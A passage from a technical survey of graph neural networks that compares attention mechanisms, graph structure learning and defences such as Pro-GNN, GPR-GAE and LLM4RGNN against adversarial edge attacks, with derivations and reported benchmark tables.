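The construction relies on the identity LeakyReLU$(t)$ + LeakyReLU$(-t)$ = $0.8\,|t|$. Reversing the sign of the attention parameters gives a measure that scores dissimilar nodes higher, which could be useful on a heterophilous graph. Attention therefore does not require premise 1, that harmful neighbours are those with a different label.

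The task loss has to determine which of these measures the network learns. Unlike CARE-GNN's hard selection of neighbours, soft weights have a useful gradient. If $m_u = W h_u$ is the message from $u$ and $m_v = \sum_u \alpha_{vu} m_u$ is the weighted average, then

$$\frac{\partial m_v}{\partial e_{vu}} = \alpha_{vu}\,(m_u - m_v)$$

The training signal for a neighbour's score is therefore proportional to its current weight. A neighbour with a weight of 0.01 barely affects training, so the network is slow to correct a score that is wrongly low. The signal also fades once the network classifies its training nodes correctly, even if it has memorised them and still gives useless neighbours a lot of weight.

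### A task in which every neighbour is useless

*GATE* (Mustafa and Burkholz, 2024) tests whether attention can ignore neighbours altogether. In its synthetic task, each node's features directly encode its class, so a model that ignored the edges could classify every node perfectly. One set of graphs had 1,000 nodes, randomly assigned classes and a 1% chance of an edge between any two nodes, which gives each node about ten neighbours. The others used the edges of Cora, with either its real labels or random ones. The paper uses "GAT" to mean GATv2, so the original GAT's fixed ranking of neighbours cannot explain the results.

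The table gives the highest test accuracy during training, in per cent. GATE is Mustafa and Burkholz's own method.

| Graph and labels | Layers | GAT | GATE | GraphSAGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora, real labels | 2 | 94.6 | 100 | 98.8 |
| Cora, real labels | 5 | 88.5 | 99.7 | 92.4 |
| Cora, random labels | 1 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Cora, random labels | 2 | 57.0 | 100 | 100 |
| Cora, random labels | 5 | 36.7 | 100 | 99.6 |
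| Random graph, 8 classes | 2 | 97.6 | 100 | 100 |
| Random graph, 8 classes | 5 | 38.4 | 100 | 100 |

GAT does worst with random labels and several layers. It does better with real labels because most of a paper's neighbours in Cora share its label, so averaging them does little harm. With only two classes, even a five-layer GAT reached 99.6% on the random graph.

GraphSAGE almost solves the task without attention, because the version tested keeps a node's own vector separate from its neighbours' average. The task is therefore hard only for networks that blend the two.

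### Why lowering one weight raises another

GATv2 can in principle express the right weights, so Mustafa and Burkholz looked for the problem in how it is trained. For two linked nodes $u$ and $v$ that should ignore each other, $e_{vu}$ has to be far below $e_{vv}$, and $e_{uv}$ far below $e_{uu}$. They argue that an attention parameter that helps meet one of these conditions tends to work against the other.

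The simplest case is a GATv2 that uses the same matrix for both nodes. Let $z_v$ and $z_u$ be one entry of $W h_v$ and $W h_u$, let $a$ be the attention parameter for this entry, and write $\phi$ for LeakyReLU. The entry then contributes

$$a\,[\phi(z_v + z_u) - \phi(2 z_v)] \quad \text{to } e_{vu} - e_{vv}$$

$$a\,[\phi(z_v + z_u) - \phi(2 z_u)] \quad \text{to } e_{uv} - e_{uu}$$

Since $\phi$ is an increasing function and $z_v + z_u$ lies between $2z_v$ and $2z_u$, the two brackets have opposite signs whenever $z_v$ and $z_u$ differ.

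Suppose $z_v = 3$, $z_u = -1$ and $a = 1$. The contributions are 2 − 6 = −4 for $v$ and 2 + 0.4 = 2.4 for $u$. Relative to each node's own weight, $u$'s weight in $v$'s neighbourhood falls to 2% of its earlier value, but $v$'s weight in $u$'s neighbourhood grows elevenfold.

A second entry with the values swapped would contribute +2.4 and −4. Together, the two entries lower both differences by 1.6, which leaves each neighbour with 20% of the weight that the node gives itself. Reducing this to 1% requires attention parameters 2.9 times as large. Entries in which both nodes have the same sign don't help, because their two contributions cancel. With values of 3 and 1, for example, the contributions are −2 and +2.

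Mustafa and Burkholz extend the argument to networks with separate matrices for the two nodes by checking each combination of signs. They conclude that shutting off many edges requires many features and large attention parameters.

### The conservation law

Training rarely produces such large parameters, and a conservation law helps to explain why. Mustafa, Bojchevski and Burkholz (2023), in *Are GATs Out of Balance?*, proved it for a GAT that uses the same matrix for both nodes. For each unit $i$ in a hidden layer $l$,

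$$\|W^{l}[i,:]\|^2 - (a^{l}[i])^2 - \|W^{l+1}[:,i]\|^2 = c$$

The first term is the squared length of the weights entering the unit, the second is the square of its attention parameter, and the third is the squared length of the weights leaving it. The first term minus the other two stays constant during training, at a value $c$ determined by the initial weights and attention parameter. The law is exact for infinitely small training steps and held approximately in experiments with ordinary step sizes.

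Suppose the incoming and outgoing terms both start at 1 and the attention parameter starts at 0, so that $c = 0$. If the attention parameter grows to 2.9, its square is 8.4, so the incoming term must exceed the outgoing term by 8.4. A deep network can't easily maintain this difference, because the weights leaving one layer are the weights entering the next, and very large or small weights make the outputs explode or vanish. The law also implies that a parameter tends to change less, relative to its size, as it grows. The law doesn't constrain a network with only one layer, which is consistent with the one-layer GAT's success on the synthetic task.

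The argument from this law to GAT's failure is informal. Larger incoming weights would also enlarge $z_v$ and $z_u$, so a smaller attention parameter would be enough. Memorisation may also contribute to the failure. On Cora with random labels, the five-layer GAT classified all its training nodes correctly, but its test accuracy was only 32.1% when its training loss was lowest. By then, the task loss provided little gradient to change the attention weights.

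Initial weights affect training in general. Mustafa and colleagues raised a ten-layer GAT's accuracy on the real Cora task from 39.3% to 80.2% by choosing initial weights that make $c$ zero. But just starting the attention parameters at zero did not lead GAT to ignore neighbours. In that test on Cora with random labels, a two-layer GAT reached 52.7% accuracy and a five-layer GAT reached 36.2%.

### GATE

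Mustafa and Burkholz's remedy is to use one set of attention parameters for neighbours and another for the node itself:

$$e_{vu} = \begin{cases} a_s^\top \phi(U h_u + V h_v) & \text{if } u \neq v \\ a_t^\top \phi(U h_v + V h_v) & \text{if } u = v \end{cases}$$

$U$ and $V$ are trained matrices, and $\phi$ is now ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. A negative $a_s$ lowers the scores of all neighbours, and a positive $a_t$ raises the node's own score. In the earlier example with values of 3 and −1, setting $a_s = -1$ and $a_t = 1$ changes the two differences to −8 and −2. Attention between the nodes therefore weakens in both directions, even with only one entry and small parameters. If $U$, $V$ and $W$ are the same matrix, GATE adds only one parameter for each entry of the layer's output.

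GATE also learned much faster than GAT. On Cora with random labels, a five-layer GATE reached its lowest training loss after 23 epochs, compared with 1,299 for GAT. GATE apparently learned to ignore the neighbours more easily than to memorise the labels.

A network that always ignored neighbours would also pass this test, so Mustafa and Burkholz added a second one in which a node's label depends only on its neighbours' features. They generated the labels with a random GAT that leaves out each node's own features. When the labels depended on neighbours up to three steps away, a four-layer GAT reached 75.9% accuracy and a four-layer GATE reached 89.0%. The gap was smaller when the labels depended only on direct neighbours, with 92.3% for a one-layer GAT and 93.5% for a one-layer GATE.

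GATE mainly controls how much the neighbourhood as a whole contributes. All of a node's neighbours share the parameters $a_s$, so GATE ranks them with essentially the same kind of formula as GATv2. Premise 2 requires telling a fraudulent neighbour from an honest one, and GATE is no better at this than GATv2.

### Results on heterophilous graphs

Mustafa and Burkholz also tested GATE on five graphs from a heterophily benchmark. In the plain setting, all networks had five or ten layers and no skip connections (which carry a layer's input past it unchanged) or normalisation. In the second setting, the networks had both of these standard additions. The "-sep" models also keep a node's own vector separate from its neighbours' vectors. The table gives accuracy for the first two graphs and AUC for the others, in per cent.

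| Graph | MLP, plain | GAT, plain | GATE, plain | GAT, with additions | GAT-sep, with additions | GATE-sep, with additions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| roman-empire | 65.1 | 26.1 | 75.6 | 80.9 | 88.8 | 89.8 |
| amazon-ratings | 43.3 | 45.6 | 45.7 | 49.1 | 52.7 | 54.5 |
| minesweeper | 50.7 | 50.8 | 66.1 | 92.0 | 93.9 | 94.2 |
| tolokers | 62.7 | 63.6 | 66.6 | 83.7 | 83.8 | 84.5 |
| questions | 59.4 | 57.7 | 63.0 | 77.4 | 76.8 | 78.2 |

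In the plain setting, GATE beats GAT on roman-empire by almost 50 points. Only 5% of this graph's edges connect nodes of the same class, and in some layers GATE put nearly all the weight on the node's own vector for most nodes. But the MLP, which ignores the edges, also beats GAT by 39 points, so GATE's lead mostly reflects how badly a deep, plain GAT performs.

The standard additions raise GAT's accuracy on roman-empire from 26.1% to 80.9%. They let a node's own features bypass neighbour aggregation, so attention no longer has to suppress the neighbours. GATE-sep beats GAT-sep by 0.3 to 1.8 points, so its attention parameters still seem to help, but the standard additions solve most of the problem.

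Minesweeper, one of the graphs in this benchmark, is not heterophilous by the usual measure. Its homophily ratio is 0.68, which is also what random edges would give if one of its two classes made up 80% of the nodes.

On smaller graphs, GATE's advantage was largest where neighbours tend to differ. With two layers, it raised accuracy from 56.7% to 67.6% on Texas, a heterophilous graph with 183 nodes, but only from 80.0% to 80.8% on Cora. *All Routes Lead to Collapse* (2026) reports that a GCN can also beat GAT on Texas. On Texas and two similar graphs, a trained GAT's vectors also collapsed towards a few dimensions more than those of a GCN with the same depth and width. Averaging alone cannot explain the difference, since both networks average over neighbours.

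Mustafa and Burkholz's largest claim for a standard graph is that GATE reaches 79.6% accuracy on ogbn-arxiv, against 71.9% for GAT. Their GATE network had twelve layers, while the GAT figure comes from Brody and colleagues' three-layer network, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of attention from that of depth. Ma, Wu and colleagues tested 13 networks on this graph in 2026 and got accuracies between 69.8% and 72.5%, but they did not test GATE.

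### Training attention on links

The task loss judges attention weights only indirectly, so some methods give them a training signal of their own. SuperGAT, which Kim and Oh (2022), in *How to Find Your Friendly Neighborhood*, proposed, trains them to predict whether a link exists. It estimates the probability of a link as

$$p_{vu} = \sigma\big((W h_v)^\top W h_u\big)$$

where $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function. The positive examples are the graph's edges, and the negative ones are randomly chosen pairs of unlinked nodes. SuperGAT adds the cross-entropy loss for these predictions, multiplied by a chosen factor, to the classification loss. This provides a signal even where no node has a label.

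One version of SuperGAT multiplies GAT's original score (before LeakyReLU) by $p_{vu}$ to reduce the influence of unlikely links. If the original score is 2, a link with a probability of 0.9 gets 1.8 and one with a probability of 0.1 gets 0.2. But if the score is −2, the likely link gets −1.8 and the unlikely one gets −0.2, so the unlikely link receives more weight.

Another weakness is that SuperGAT treats every existing edge as a positive example, including the false ones, so it can only detect a false edge that doesn't fit the pattern of the others. Kim and Oh treat cross-class edges as noise in this training signal, which makes the signal less reliable on graphs with low homophily. The number of examples, which grows with the average degree, also matters. Kim and Oh generated 144 synthetic graphs that varied in homophily and average degree, and derived a rule for choosing a form of attention.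 The rule held on 15 of 17 real graphs.

An attention score that predicts links well also does not necessarily identify neighbours of the same class well. Kim and Oh compared attention weights with an ideal that divides all the weight equally among the node itself and its same-class neighbours. GAT's original score came closer to this ideal than the dot product $(W h_v)^\top W h_u$, but the dot product was better at predicting links. Training attention directly on whether neighbours share a label would avoid this mismatch, but it would need edges with labelled nodes at both ends, as LAGCN does.

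### Adjusting how selective attention is

Ma, Wu and colleagues' additions leave the training signal unchanged. One is a temperature $T$, a single trained number per layer that divides all scores before the softmax. A low temperature exaggerates the differences between neighbours' weights, and a high one makes the weights more equal. Dividing the scores by 0.35 has the same effect as making the attention parameters 2.9 times as large, so a low temperature might also help a GAT shut off neighbours. Ma, Wu and colleagues did not run Mustafa and Burkholz's synthetic tests, which could have shown whether it does.

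Their other addition is a gate, which multiplies each entry of a node's vector by a trained value between 0 and 1, so it filters features rather than neighbours. On Pokec, a social network and one of their five heterophilous test graphs, the gate raised GAT's accuracy from 71.1% to 76.2%, while the temperature alone raised it only to 71.2%. On OAG-Chem, a graph of chemistry papers, the gate alone lowered accuracy from 17.3% to 14.4%, but the gate and temperature together raised it to 18.0%. On ogbn-products, a graph of products, the temperature alone lowered accuracy from 78.9% to 77.9%.

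Ma, Wu and colleagues studied synthetic graphs with two classes and mostly same-class edges. They proved that when the features are noisy enough, a sufficiently high temperature separates the classes better than the standard value of 1. High temperatures bring attention close to a plain average, so the best response to very unreliable scores is to filter less. *On Classification Thresholds for Graph Attention with Edge Features* (Fountoulakis, He and colleagues, 2022) proves a similar result for attention that scores edges using edge features. If those features are too noisy, most attention weights are nearly uniform, and attention has no advantage over plain graph convolution.

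## Filters trained by graph reconstruction, simulated attacks and language models

Besides node labels and the task loss, a filter can learn from the graph's structure, simulated attacks, or a language model's judgements of the text attached to the nodes. Each of these signals defines a good link differently, and each definition includes some harmful links.

### Graph structure learning

Graph structure learning trains the links or their weights together with the network that uses them. Han, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Informative Graph Structure Learning*, give the general objective as

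$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}}\big(\mathrm{GNN}(S, X), Y\big) + \lambda\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{reg}}(S)$$

where $S$ is a matrix of link weights that replaces the adjacency matrix $A$. The first term is the classification loss, and the second penalises graphs that lack some desired property, such as similar features at both ends of a link. A good link is therefore one that lowers the total loss. Pairs of nodes without a link can also gain weight, so these methods add neighbours as well as removing them.

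$S$ has an entry for every pair of nodes, or 7.3 million entries for Cora and 389 million for PubMed. Most recent methods avoid training so many numbers by computing the weights from node vectors with a similarity measure. They keep only each node's $K$ most similar partners.

This measure can have parameters of its own. For the Mahalanobis distance, a common choice is $M = Q^\top Q$, which gives

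$$d_M(x_u, x_v) = \|Q(x_u - x_v)\|$$

Each row of the trained matrix $Q$ is a direction in feature space. With several rows, the distance can separate the seven subjects of a citation network, which CARE-GNN cannot do with its single direction. A function such as $\exp(-d_M^2)$ converts the distance into a weight.

The weighted cosine measure uses $m$ trained vectors of feature weights, $w_1$ to $w_m$, and averages the results:

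$$s_{uv} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{p=1}^{m} \cos(w_p \circ h_u,\; w_p \circ h_v)$$

For the earlier vectors (5, 1) and (5, −1), the unweighted cosine is 0.92 and the weighted cosine is −0.6, so their average is 0.16. With several weight vectors, the measure can compare nodes in several respects at once.

IDGL (Iterative Deep Graph Learning, 2020) uses this measure. *Rethinking Structure Learning for Graph Neural Networks* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes how IDGL transforms the node features, links nodes with high cosine similarity, adds the new graph to the original one and trains everything together. IDGL also repeats the process, using the network's latest vectors to compute a new graph. Better vectors should give a better graph, which should give better vectors.

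Errors can reinforce each other in the same way. Suppose a false link joins two nodes that have no other neighbours and whose vectors are (1, 0) and (0, 1). Their cosine similarity is 0, so a filter would remove the link. But if each node first averages its vector with its neighbour's, the false link gives both nodes the vector (0.5, 0.5), and their similarity rises to 1. IDGL is partly protected because it computes its first similarities from the features before any averaging. However, it also combines the learned graph with the original one, so a false link keeps part of its weight even if its similarity is zero.

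### Pro-GNN

Pro-GNN, a defence from 2020, trains the entries of $S$ directly. Apart from a correction for node degree, its loss is

$$\|S - A\|_F^2 + \alpha \|S\|_1 + \beta \|S\|_* + \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_{u,v} S_{uv}\|x_u - x_v\|^2 + \gamma\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{GNN}}$$

The first term adds up the squared changes to the given graph, which keeps $S$ close to $A$. The second adds up the link weights, which favours a sparse graph. The fourth puts a larger penalty on links between nodes whose features differ more, and the last is the classification loss.

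The third term is the sum of the matrix's singular values. It favours a matrix of low rank, meaning one that can be described by a few patterns. Two separate communities, each with every node linked to itself and to all the others in its community, give a matrix of rank 2. A single link between the communities raises the rank to 4. Attacks that connect unrelated parts of a graph tend to raise the rank, so this term discourages the links they add, but it also discourages genuine links between communities.

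Without the low-rank and classification terms, the best value for each entry is easy to find by setting the derivative to zero:

$$S_{uv} = A_{uv} - \frac{\alpha}{2} - \frac{\lambda}{4}\|x_u - x_v\|^2$$

or zero if this is negative. With $\alpha = 0.1$ and $\lambda = 0.4$, an existing link keeps a weight of 0.85 if the squared distance between its nodes is 1, and 0.15 if it is 8. A pair with no link always stays at zero. These three terms therefore amount to a soft filter with a fixed distance formula. Only the other two terms can create links or judge them by anything except features.

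The first term also makes the method circular, because it pulls $S$ towards the given graph, which an attacker may already have changed. Small values of $\alpha$ and $\lambda$ leave most adversarial edges in place, while large values also reduce the weight of many genuine edges.

Pro-GNN's benefit depends on the attack. In *Can Large Language Models Improve the Adversarial Robustness of Graph Neural Networks?*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested it against two poisoning attacks that were not adapted to it. Under Metattack, with a budget of 20% of the edges, a plain GCN had an accuracy of 57.4% on Cora, while Pro-GNN reached 76.1%. The other attack, DICE, removes links within classes and adds links between them at random. Under DICE with a budget of 40%, the two models were nearly equal on Cora, with 71.6% for the GCN and 71.8% for Pro-GNN, but Pro-GNN led on CiteSeer by 68.0% to 64.0%.

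Deletions may explain part of the difference. Zhang and colleagues' counts imply that nearly all of Metattack's changes to Cora were added edges, compared with only about half of DICE's. Removing false edges cannot restore the genuine ones that DICE deleted. Pro-GNN is also slow because of its many parameters, and on PubMed it produced no result within 15 days.

### Link prediction and contrastive learning

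A filter can also learn by predicting which nodes are linked, as SuperGAT and RS-GNN do. One version of GAug, another method from 2020, trains a two-layer GCN to predict links, then adds the most probable missing edges and deletes the least probable existing ones. These filters treat a link as good if it resembles the others in the graph, even if the linked nodes have different labels. In the graph where every edge joins a blue node to an orange one, a link predictor could learn that blue–orange links are normal.

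As with SuperGAT, the positive examples include any false links in the graph. If an attacker adds 20% more edges, a sixth of the positive examples are false. When thousands of fake accounts link to popular honest users, the predictor can learn that such links are typical and may suggest more of them.

Contrastive learning compares two versions of the same graph. It trains the network to give a node similar vectors in both versions and to keep different nodes apart. If $z_i$ and $\tilde{z}_i$ are the two vectors of node $i$, a common loss is

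$$-\log \frac{\exp(\mathrm{sim}(\tilde{z}_i, z_i))}{\sum_j \exp(\mathrm{sim}(\tilde{z}_i, z_j))}$$

With three nodes, the loss is 0.55 if the node's similarity is 1 to itself and 0 to the other two, and 1.10 if all three similarities are equal.

SUBLIME compares the original graph with a learned one in this way, so a learned link is good if it keeps each node recognisable from its place in the original graph. If the original contains false links, the learned graph has to agree with those too. The loss also pushes apart nodes of the same class, because it doesn't use class labels.

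STABLE, a contrastive defence, learns node vectors using slightly altered copies of the graph as positive examples and copies with shuffled features as negative ones. This assumes that a small random change to the graph does not change what a node is. STABLE then removes edges between nodes whose vectors have low similarity and adds edges between nodes with high similarity. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, its accuracy under Metattack with a 20% budget fell from 85.1% to 78.7% on Cora and fell further on PubMed, from 84.1% to 72.5%.

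### Pseudo-labels and rarity in fraud detection

Some fraud detectors that lack labels compute pseudo-labels, which are estimates of which nodes are fraudulent. TAM and ADA-GAD do this, remove links that appear to join honest and fraudulent nodes, and repeat the process on the remaining graph. A related method, HUGE, measures how much a node differs from its neighbours and needs neither labels nor pseudo-labels.

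All three methods rely on fraudsters differing from their neighbours. If a fraudster writes like an honest user, his links to honest users look normal. A method with pseudo-labels then keeps those links, and averaging over them makes him look more honest in the next round.

*CAMERA* (Pan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) calls this imitation of honest language "semantic camouflage". It tests unsupervised detectors on four graphs with text, using the same text embeddings for its own method and its competitors. The table gives the AUC in per cent.

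| Method | Reddit | Instagram | Amazon Video | Yelp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAM | 63.1 | 47.5 | out of memory | out of memory |
| ADA-GAD | 64.1 | 45.0 | out of memory | out of memory |
| HUGE | 60.6 | 44.1 | 51.8 | out of memory |
| CAMERA | 65.1 | 58.2 | 63.1 | 61.7 |

TAM, ADA-GAD and HUGE did worse than random ranking on Instagram. Reversing HUGE's ranking would have given an AUC of 55.9%, which suggests that fraudsters there resemble their neighbours slightly more than honest users do.

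CAMERA keeps every link and uses the rarity of fraud as its training signal. Each layer compares every node's vector with three others: a GCN's average of the node's neighbourhood, a reconstruction by a small network that has learned to compress typical text vectors, and a vector derived from the average of all nodes. A gate weights the three differences for each node, based on the node and its neighbours. Training minimises these differences and the length of every node's final vector. Because most nodes are honest, the network should learn to do this best for honest ones, so CAMERA treats the nodes with the longest final vectors as suspects.

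The signal fails when rarity and fraud don't coincide. An honest user with unusual interests may get a high score, and a large group of fraudsters with similar texts may look typical. The results also depend heavily on the text embeddings, and with an older encoder, SentenceBERT, the AUC on Yelp was only 53.8%. On Instagram, comparing nodes only with their neighbours achieved 58.0%, nearly as much as the full model. Neighbours were therefore still useful there, although filters based on similarity to them failed.

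### Detectors trained on simulated attacks

Anyone with a clean graph can attack it and use the added edges as examples of bad links. GOOD-AT does this with a gradient-based attack on a trained GCN. According to *Self-supervised Adversarial Purification for Graph Neural Networks* (Lee and Park, 2025), GOOD-AT represents each edge by the features of its two nodes and the GCN's predictions for them. Several small networks then learn to distinguish original edges from adversarial ones, and the defence removes any edge that at least one network flags.

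The detectors thus accept any edge that doesn't look like the simulated attack, so they may all miss edges produced by a different attack. Removing an edge whenever a single detector flags it also increases the number of genuine edges removed. If five detectors each flag 2% of genuine edges and their errors are independent, the defence removes 9.6% of genuine edges ($1 - 0.98^5$). *GPromptShield* (Song, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses such detectors more cautiously. It keeps the flagged edges but adds a trained correction to the features of the nodes at both ends, so a node doesn't lose a genuine neighbour when a detector is wrong.

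Lee and Park train on random damage, which is cheaper to produce than an optimised attack. Their method, GPR-GAE, takes a clean graph and adds random edges, one and a half times as many as the graph already has. It then hides 20% of all edges and gives the others random weights. A network learns to assign high scores to the original edges and low scores to the added ones. (The loss printed in the paper pushes scores in these directions but has no lower bound.)

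The network scores an edge from the surroundings of its two nodes. It describes each node with eight vectors, and vector $k$ is a weighted sum of information from up to $k$ steps away:

$$H_k = \sum_{m=0}^{k} \gamma_{k,m}\, \tilde{A}^m X W$$

where $\tilde{A}$ is the normalised adjacency matrix, $W$ is a trained matrix and the trained coefficients $\gamma_{k,m}$ may be negative. A vector can therefore emphasise nodes two steps away and suppress direct neighbours. This helps when a false link has already made two direct neighbours look alike, because their wider surroundings may still differ.

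At test time, Lee and Park use the scores as new edge weights and run the network again to rescore the edges, repeating this up to five times. They prove that the weights converge if the network is a contraction, meaning that it always brings two versions of a graph closer together by at least a fixed factor. Across 100 random pairs of damaged Cora graphs, the factor was at most 0.40, so five steps would reduce the distance to the final graph to about 1% of its initial value, but other pairs could have a larger factor. The theorem also doesn't guarantee that the final graph is the clean one, since a network that gave every edge a weight of 0.5 would converge immediately.

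The table gives accuracy in per cent on clean graphs and under evasion attacks designed for an undefended GCN. The budgets are relative to the number of edges at the attacked nodes.

| Method | CiteSeer, clean | CiteSeer, budget 50% | PubMed, clean | PubMed, budget 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 71.5 | 25.3 | 75.1 | 24.1 |
| Jaccard filter | 69.8 | 40.6 | 74.3 | 36.0 |
| GOOD-AT | 68.1 | 56.6 | 73.0 | 68.9 |
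| GPR-GAE | 71.2 | 66.4 | 75.1 | 72.0 |

Both trained methods did much better than the fixed formula under attack. GOOD-AT lost 3.4 points on the clean CiteSeer graph, which is consistent with a high rate of false alarms, while GPR-GAE lost almost nothing. The advantage was smaller on ogbn-arxiv, where GPR-GAE scored 42.3% and the undefended GCN scored 33.1% at an attack budget of 50%.

Lee and Park also attacked GPR-GAE with full knowledge of its parameters. On Cora, with an attack budget of 50%, a GCN reached 61.3% accuracy with the purifier and 29.3% without it. These results cover only evasion attacks. The purifier learns what a normal graph looks like from its training graph, so an attacker who poisons that graph can also corrupt which links it treats as normal.

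### Language models as judges of links

Where nodes have text, a language model can judge whether a link makes sense. Its judgement does not come from the graph, so false links cannot corrupt it directly. Using a language model only to produce better node features gives partial protection. When Zhang and colleagues attacked six models of this kind with Metattack, accuracy fell by an average of 23.1%, compared with 35.5% for a plain GCN.

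Their own method, LLM4RGNN, has the language model judge the edges instead. It starts with a clean citation graph of 46,198 recent papers, which three known attacks then modify. The edges the attacks add serve as malicious examples, and the edges they remove, together with a sample of untouched ones, serve as genuine examples.

GPT-4 then reads the titles and abstracts of the two papers joined by each edge. It writes a short analysis and rates their relevance to each other from 1 (irrelevant) to 6 (directly relevant). Zhang and colleagues keep an answer only if it agrees with the known origin of the edge, so malicious edges need a rating of 1 to 3 and genuine ones 4 to 6. They use the remaining answers to fine-tune Mistral-7B, a much smaller model that can run locally.

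On a new graph, the small model rates every edge, and the defence removes those rated at or below a threshold. The ratings also serve as training labels for a third, even smaller network, which searches for missing links. This network adds up to nine neighbours to each node when its confidence scores are high enough.

LLM4RGNN removed 82.4% of malicious edges on average over five graphs. On Cora, it removed 951 of the 1,053 that Metattack had added. It also removed 86% to 89% of those added by DICE, although DICE was not among the three attacks in its training data. On PubMed, however, the share was only 51% to 63%. The model rates how relevant two papers are to each other rather than whether they share a label. All the papers in PubMed are about diabetes, and the classes are types of the disease, so a false link between two classes can still join closely related papers.

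Zhang and colleagues do not report how many genuine edges the method removed, though they acknowledge that a high threshold could remove useful ones. Their settings also suggest that this was a problem. They used a threshold of 1 or 2 for what appear to be the unattacked graphs, "to prevent deleting too many edges", and 2 to 4 for the others. A defender may not know whether a graph has been attacked when choosing a threshold. Kabal and colleagues found that deleting unsupported facts can lower performance, which is another reason to report how many genuine edges were removed.

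The GPT-4 ratings of 26,518 edges cost $247 at 2024 prices, and fine-tuning took less than nine hours. Zhang and colleagues estimate that asking GPT-4 about every possible pair of nodes in PubMed would cost $9.72 million. But a filter only needs to check existing edges, which would cost about $500 for the attacked PubMed graph at the training data's price per edge. The small model takes 0.7 seconds per edge on average, and processing the full ogbn-arxiv graph took seven hours.

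The table compares the accuracy, in per cent, of several defences on clean graphs and under Metattack with a 20% budget. GraphEdit also uses a language model to judge links, while HANG-quad is a network architecture designed to resist attacks without a language model.

| Method | Cora, clean | Cora, attacked | PubMed, clean | PubMed, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 84.3 | 57.4 | 85.6 | 52.1 |
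| Pro-GNN | 80.9 | 76.1 | no result | no result |
| STABLE | 85.1 | 78.7 | 84.1 | 72.5 |
| GraphEdit | 76.4 | 73.8 | 85.4 | 82.3 |
| HANG-quad | 79.4 | 74.9 | 85.0 | 84.9 |
| LLM4RGNN | 84.1 | 81.4 | 86.2 | 85.0 |

LLM4RGNN has the highest accuracy under attack on both graphs, partly because it adds edges as well as removing them. When it only removed edges, its accuracy on the attacked Cora graph was 78.7%, the same as STABLE's. Adding 9,878 edges to the graph, which originally had 5,429, raised accuracy by 2.7 points. On PubMed, HANG-quad did equally well without using any text.

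The method also depends on the text being trustworthy. Randomly replacing 10% to 40% of the text changed the method's accuracy by less than two points, but an attacker could write text to mislead the model.

### Is the learned graph necessary?

A method that learns a new graph usually changes other things too, such as the number of parameters or the network's input vectors. Zheng and colleagues tried to separate the effect of the new graph from the effects of these other changes. They use "bases" to mean the node vectors from which a method builds its graph, which may be the original features or the output of a network already trained on the labels.

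One study built new graphs from five kinds of bases, added them to four standard networks, and compared the results with those of the plain networks, which had the same choice of bases as input. The plain networks did better overall. On roman-empire, for example, a GCN reached 81.5% accuracy with the original graph and at most 72.6% with a new one.

They also removed the learned graph from eight existing structure-learning methods. One variant used the original graph instead, and the other replaced message passing on the learned graph with an MLP, which ignores links. The table gives accuracy in per cent for three of the methods.

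| Method | Graph | Cora | CiteSeer | PubMed | roman-empire |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IDGL | learned | 84.4 | 72.9 | 76.6 | 44.4 |
| IDGL | original | 82.4 | 73.1 | 73.5 | 41.2 |
| IDGL | none (MLP) | 83.2 | 72.6 | 79.2 | 50.4 |
| GRCN | learned | 83.8 | 72.5 | 78.8 | 44.3 |
| GRCN | original | 81.7 | 69.6 | 79.1 | 45.8 |
| GRCN | none (MLP) | 79.4 | 71.4 | 78.1 | 45.9 |
| GloGNN | learned | 78.1 | 72.0 | 87.9 | 66.2 |
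| GloGNN | original | 73.5 | 72.3 | 87.6 | 66.0 |
| GloGNN | none (MLP) | 73.9 | 72.1 | 87.6 | 66.5 |

Zheng and colleagues conclude that structure learning is unnecessary in most cases and that the gains come from the pretrained bases. The MLP results support this for IDGL on PubMed and roman-empire, where the version without links did best. But the learned graph beat the original in eight of the twelve comparisons, six of them by about two points or more. The figures for the full versions of IDGL and GRCN come from a separate benchmark, so differences in how the experiments were run could explain gaps of this size in either direction.

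Their theoretical argument uses mutual information, written $I(Y;B)$, which measures how much knowing a node's base $B$ reduces the uncertainty about its label $Y$. Suppose a method links nodes with similar bases and then averages the bases of each node's new neighbours, which gives $B'$. If $B'$ depends on the label only through $B$, then

$$I(Y; B') \le I(Y; B)$$

because no calculation on $B$ can add information about the label that $B$ lacks. A second theorem connects this to accuracy. With $C$ classes of equal size and information measured in bits, accuracy is at most $(I + 1)/\log_2 C$. If there are seven classes and the vectors carry 1.2 bits about the label, no classifier can exceed 78%. With two classes, as in fraud detection, the limit is never below 100% and so says nothing.

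Results on synthetic graphs with five classes were consistent with the argument. When most of the original links joined nodes of different classes, linking each node to the five nodes with the most similar features gave better results than using the original graph. But an MLP that used the same features without any links did about as well.

The inequality applies to links that depend only on the bases. A neighbour filter keeps some of the original links, and these can carry information that a node's own features lack. If a paper's subject is unclear from its words but most of the papers it cites are about biology, its links are the best evidence of its subject. The proof also assumes a fixed similarity formula, and Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that it does not extend to methods that optimise the graph directly. Pro-GNN, one such method, is not among the eight they tested.

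The theorem is also limited to how much information the vectors contain, and does not address how easily a classifier can learn to use it. Averaging a node with similar unlabelled nodes reduces noise, which can help when there are few labels. The tests that added new graphs to standard networks used half of all nodes for training, which left little room for this benefit. RS-GNN gained almost ten points on the unattacked Cora graph when only 1% of the nodes were labelled.

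Most importantly for defences, none of these experiments used attacked graphs. Replacing the learned graph with the original is harmless if the original is sound, but after an attack it restores the adversarial edges. On the attacked Cora graph, a GCN scores 57.4% and Pro-GNN 76.1%, which is evidence that changing the graph can matter after an attack. Tests on attacked graphs would benefit from comparison with an MLP on good features, since adversarial edges cannot affect it.

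Han and colleagues offer a different explanation for weak results from structure learning. Two existing methods, GRCN and RWGSL, did best on Cora and CiteSeer when they added more than 20 times as many edges as the original graph had, and adding only a few times as many could lower accuracy. The problem, they argue, is that a node's most similar neighbours also resemble each other. If $N$ neighbours each have a cosine similarity of at least $\epsilon$ with the node, their average similarity to one another is at least

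$$\frac{N\epsilon^2 - 1}{N - 1}$$

For ten neighbours and $\epsilon = 0.9$, this is 0.79, so the tenth neighbour adds little that the first nine have not already provided.

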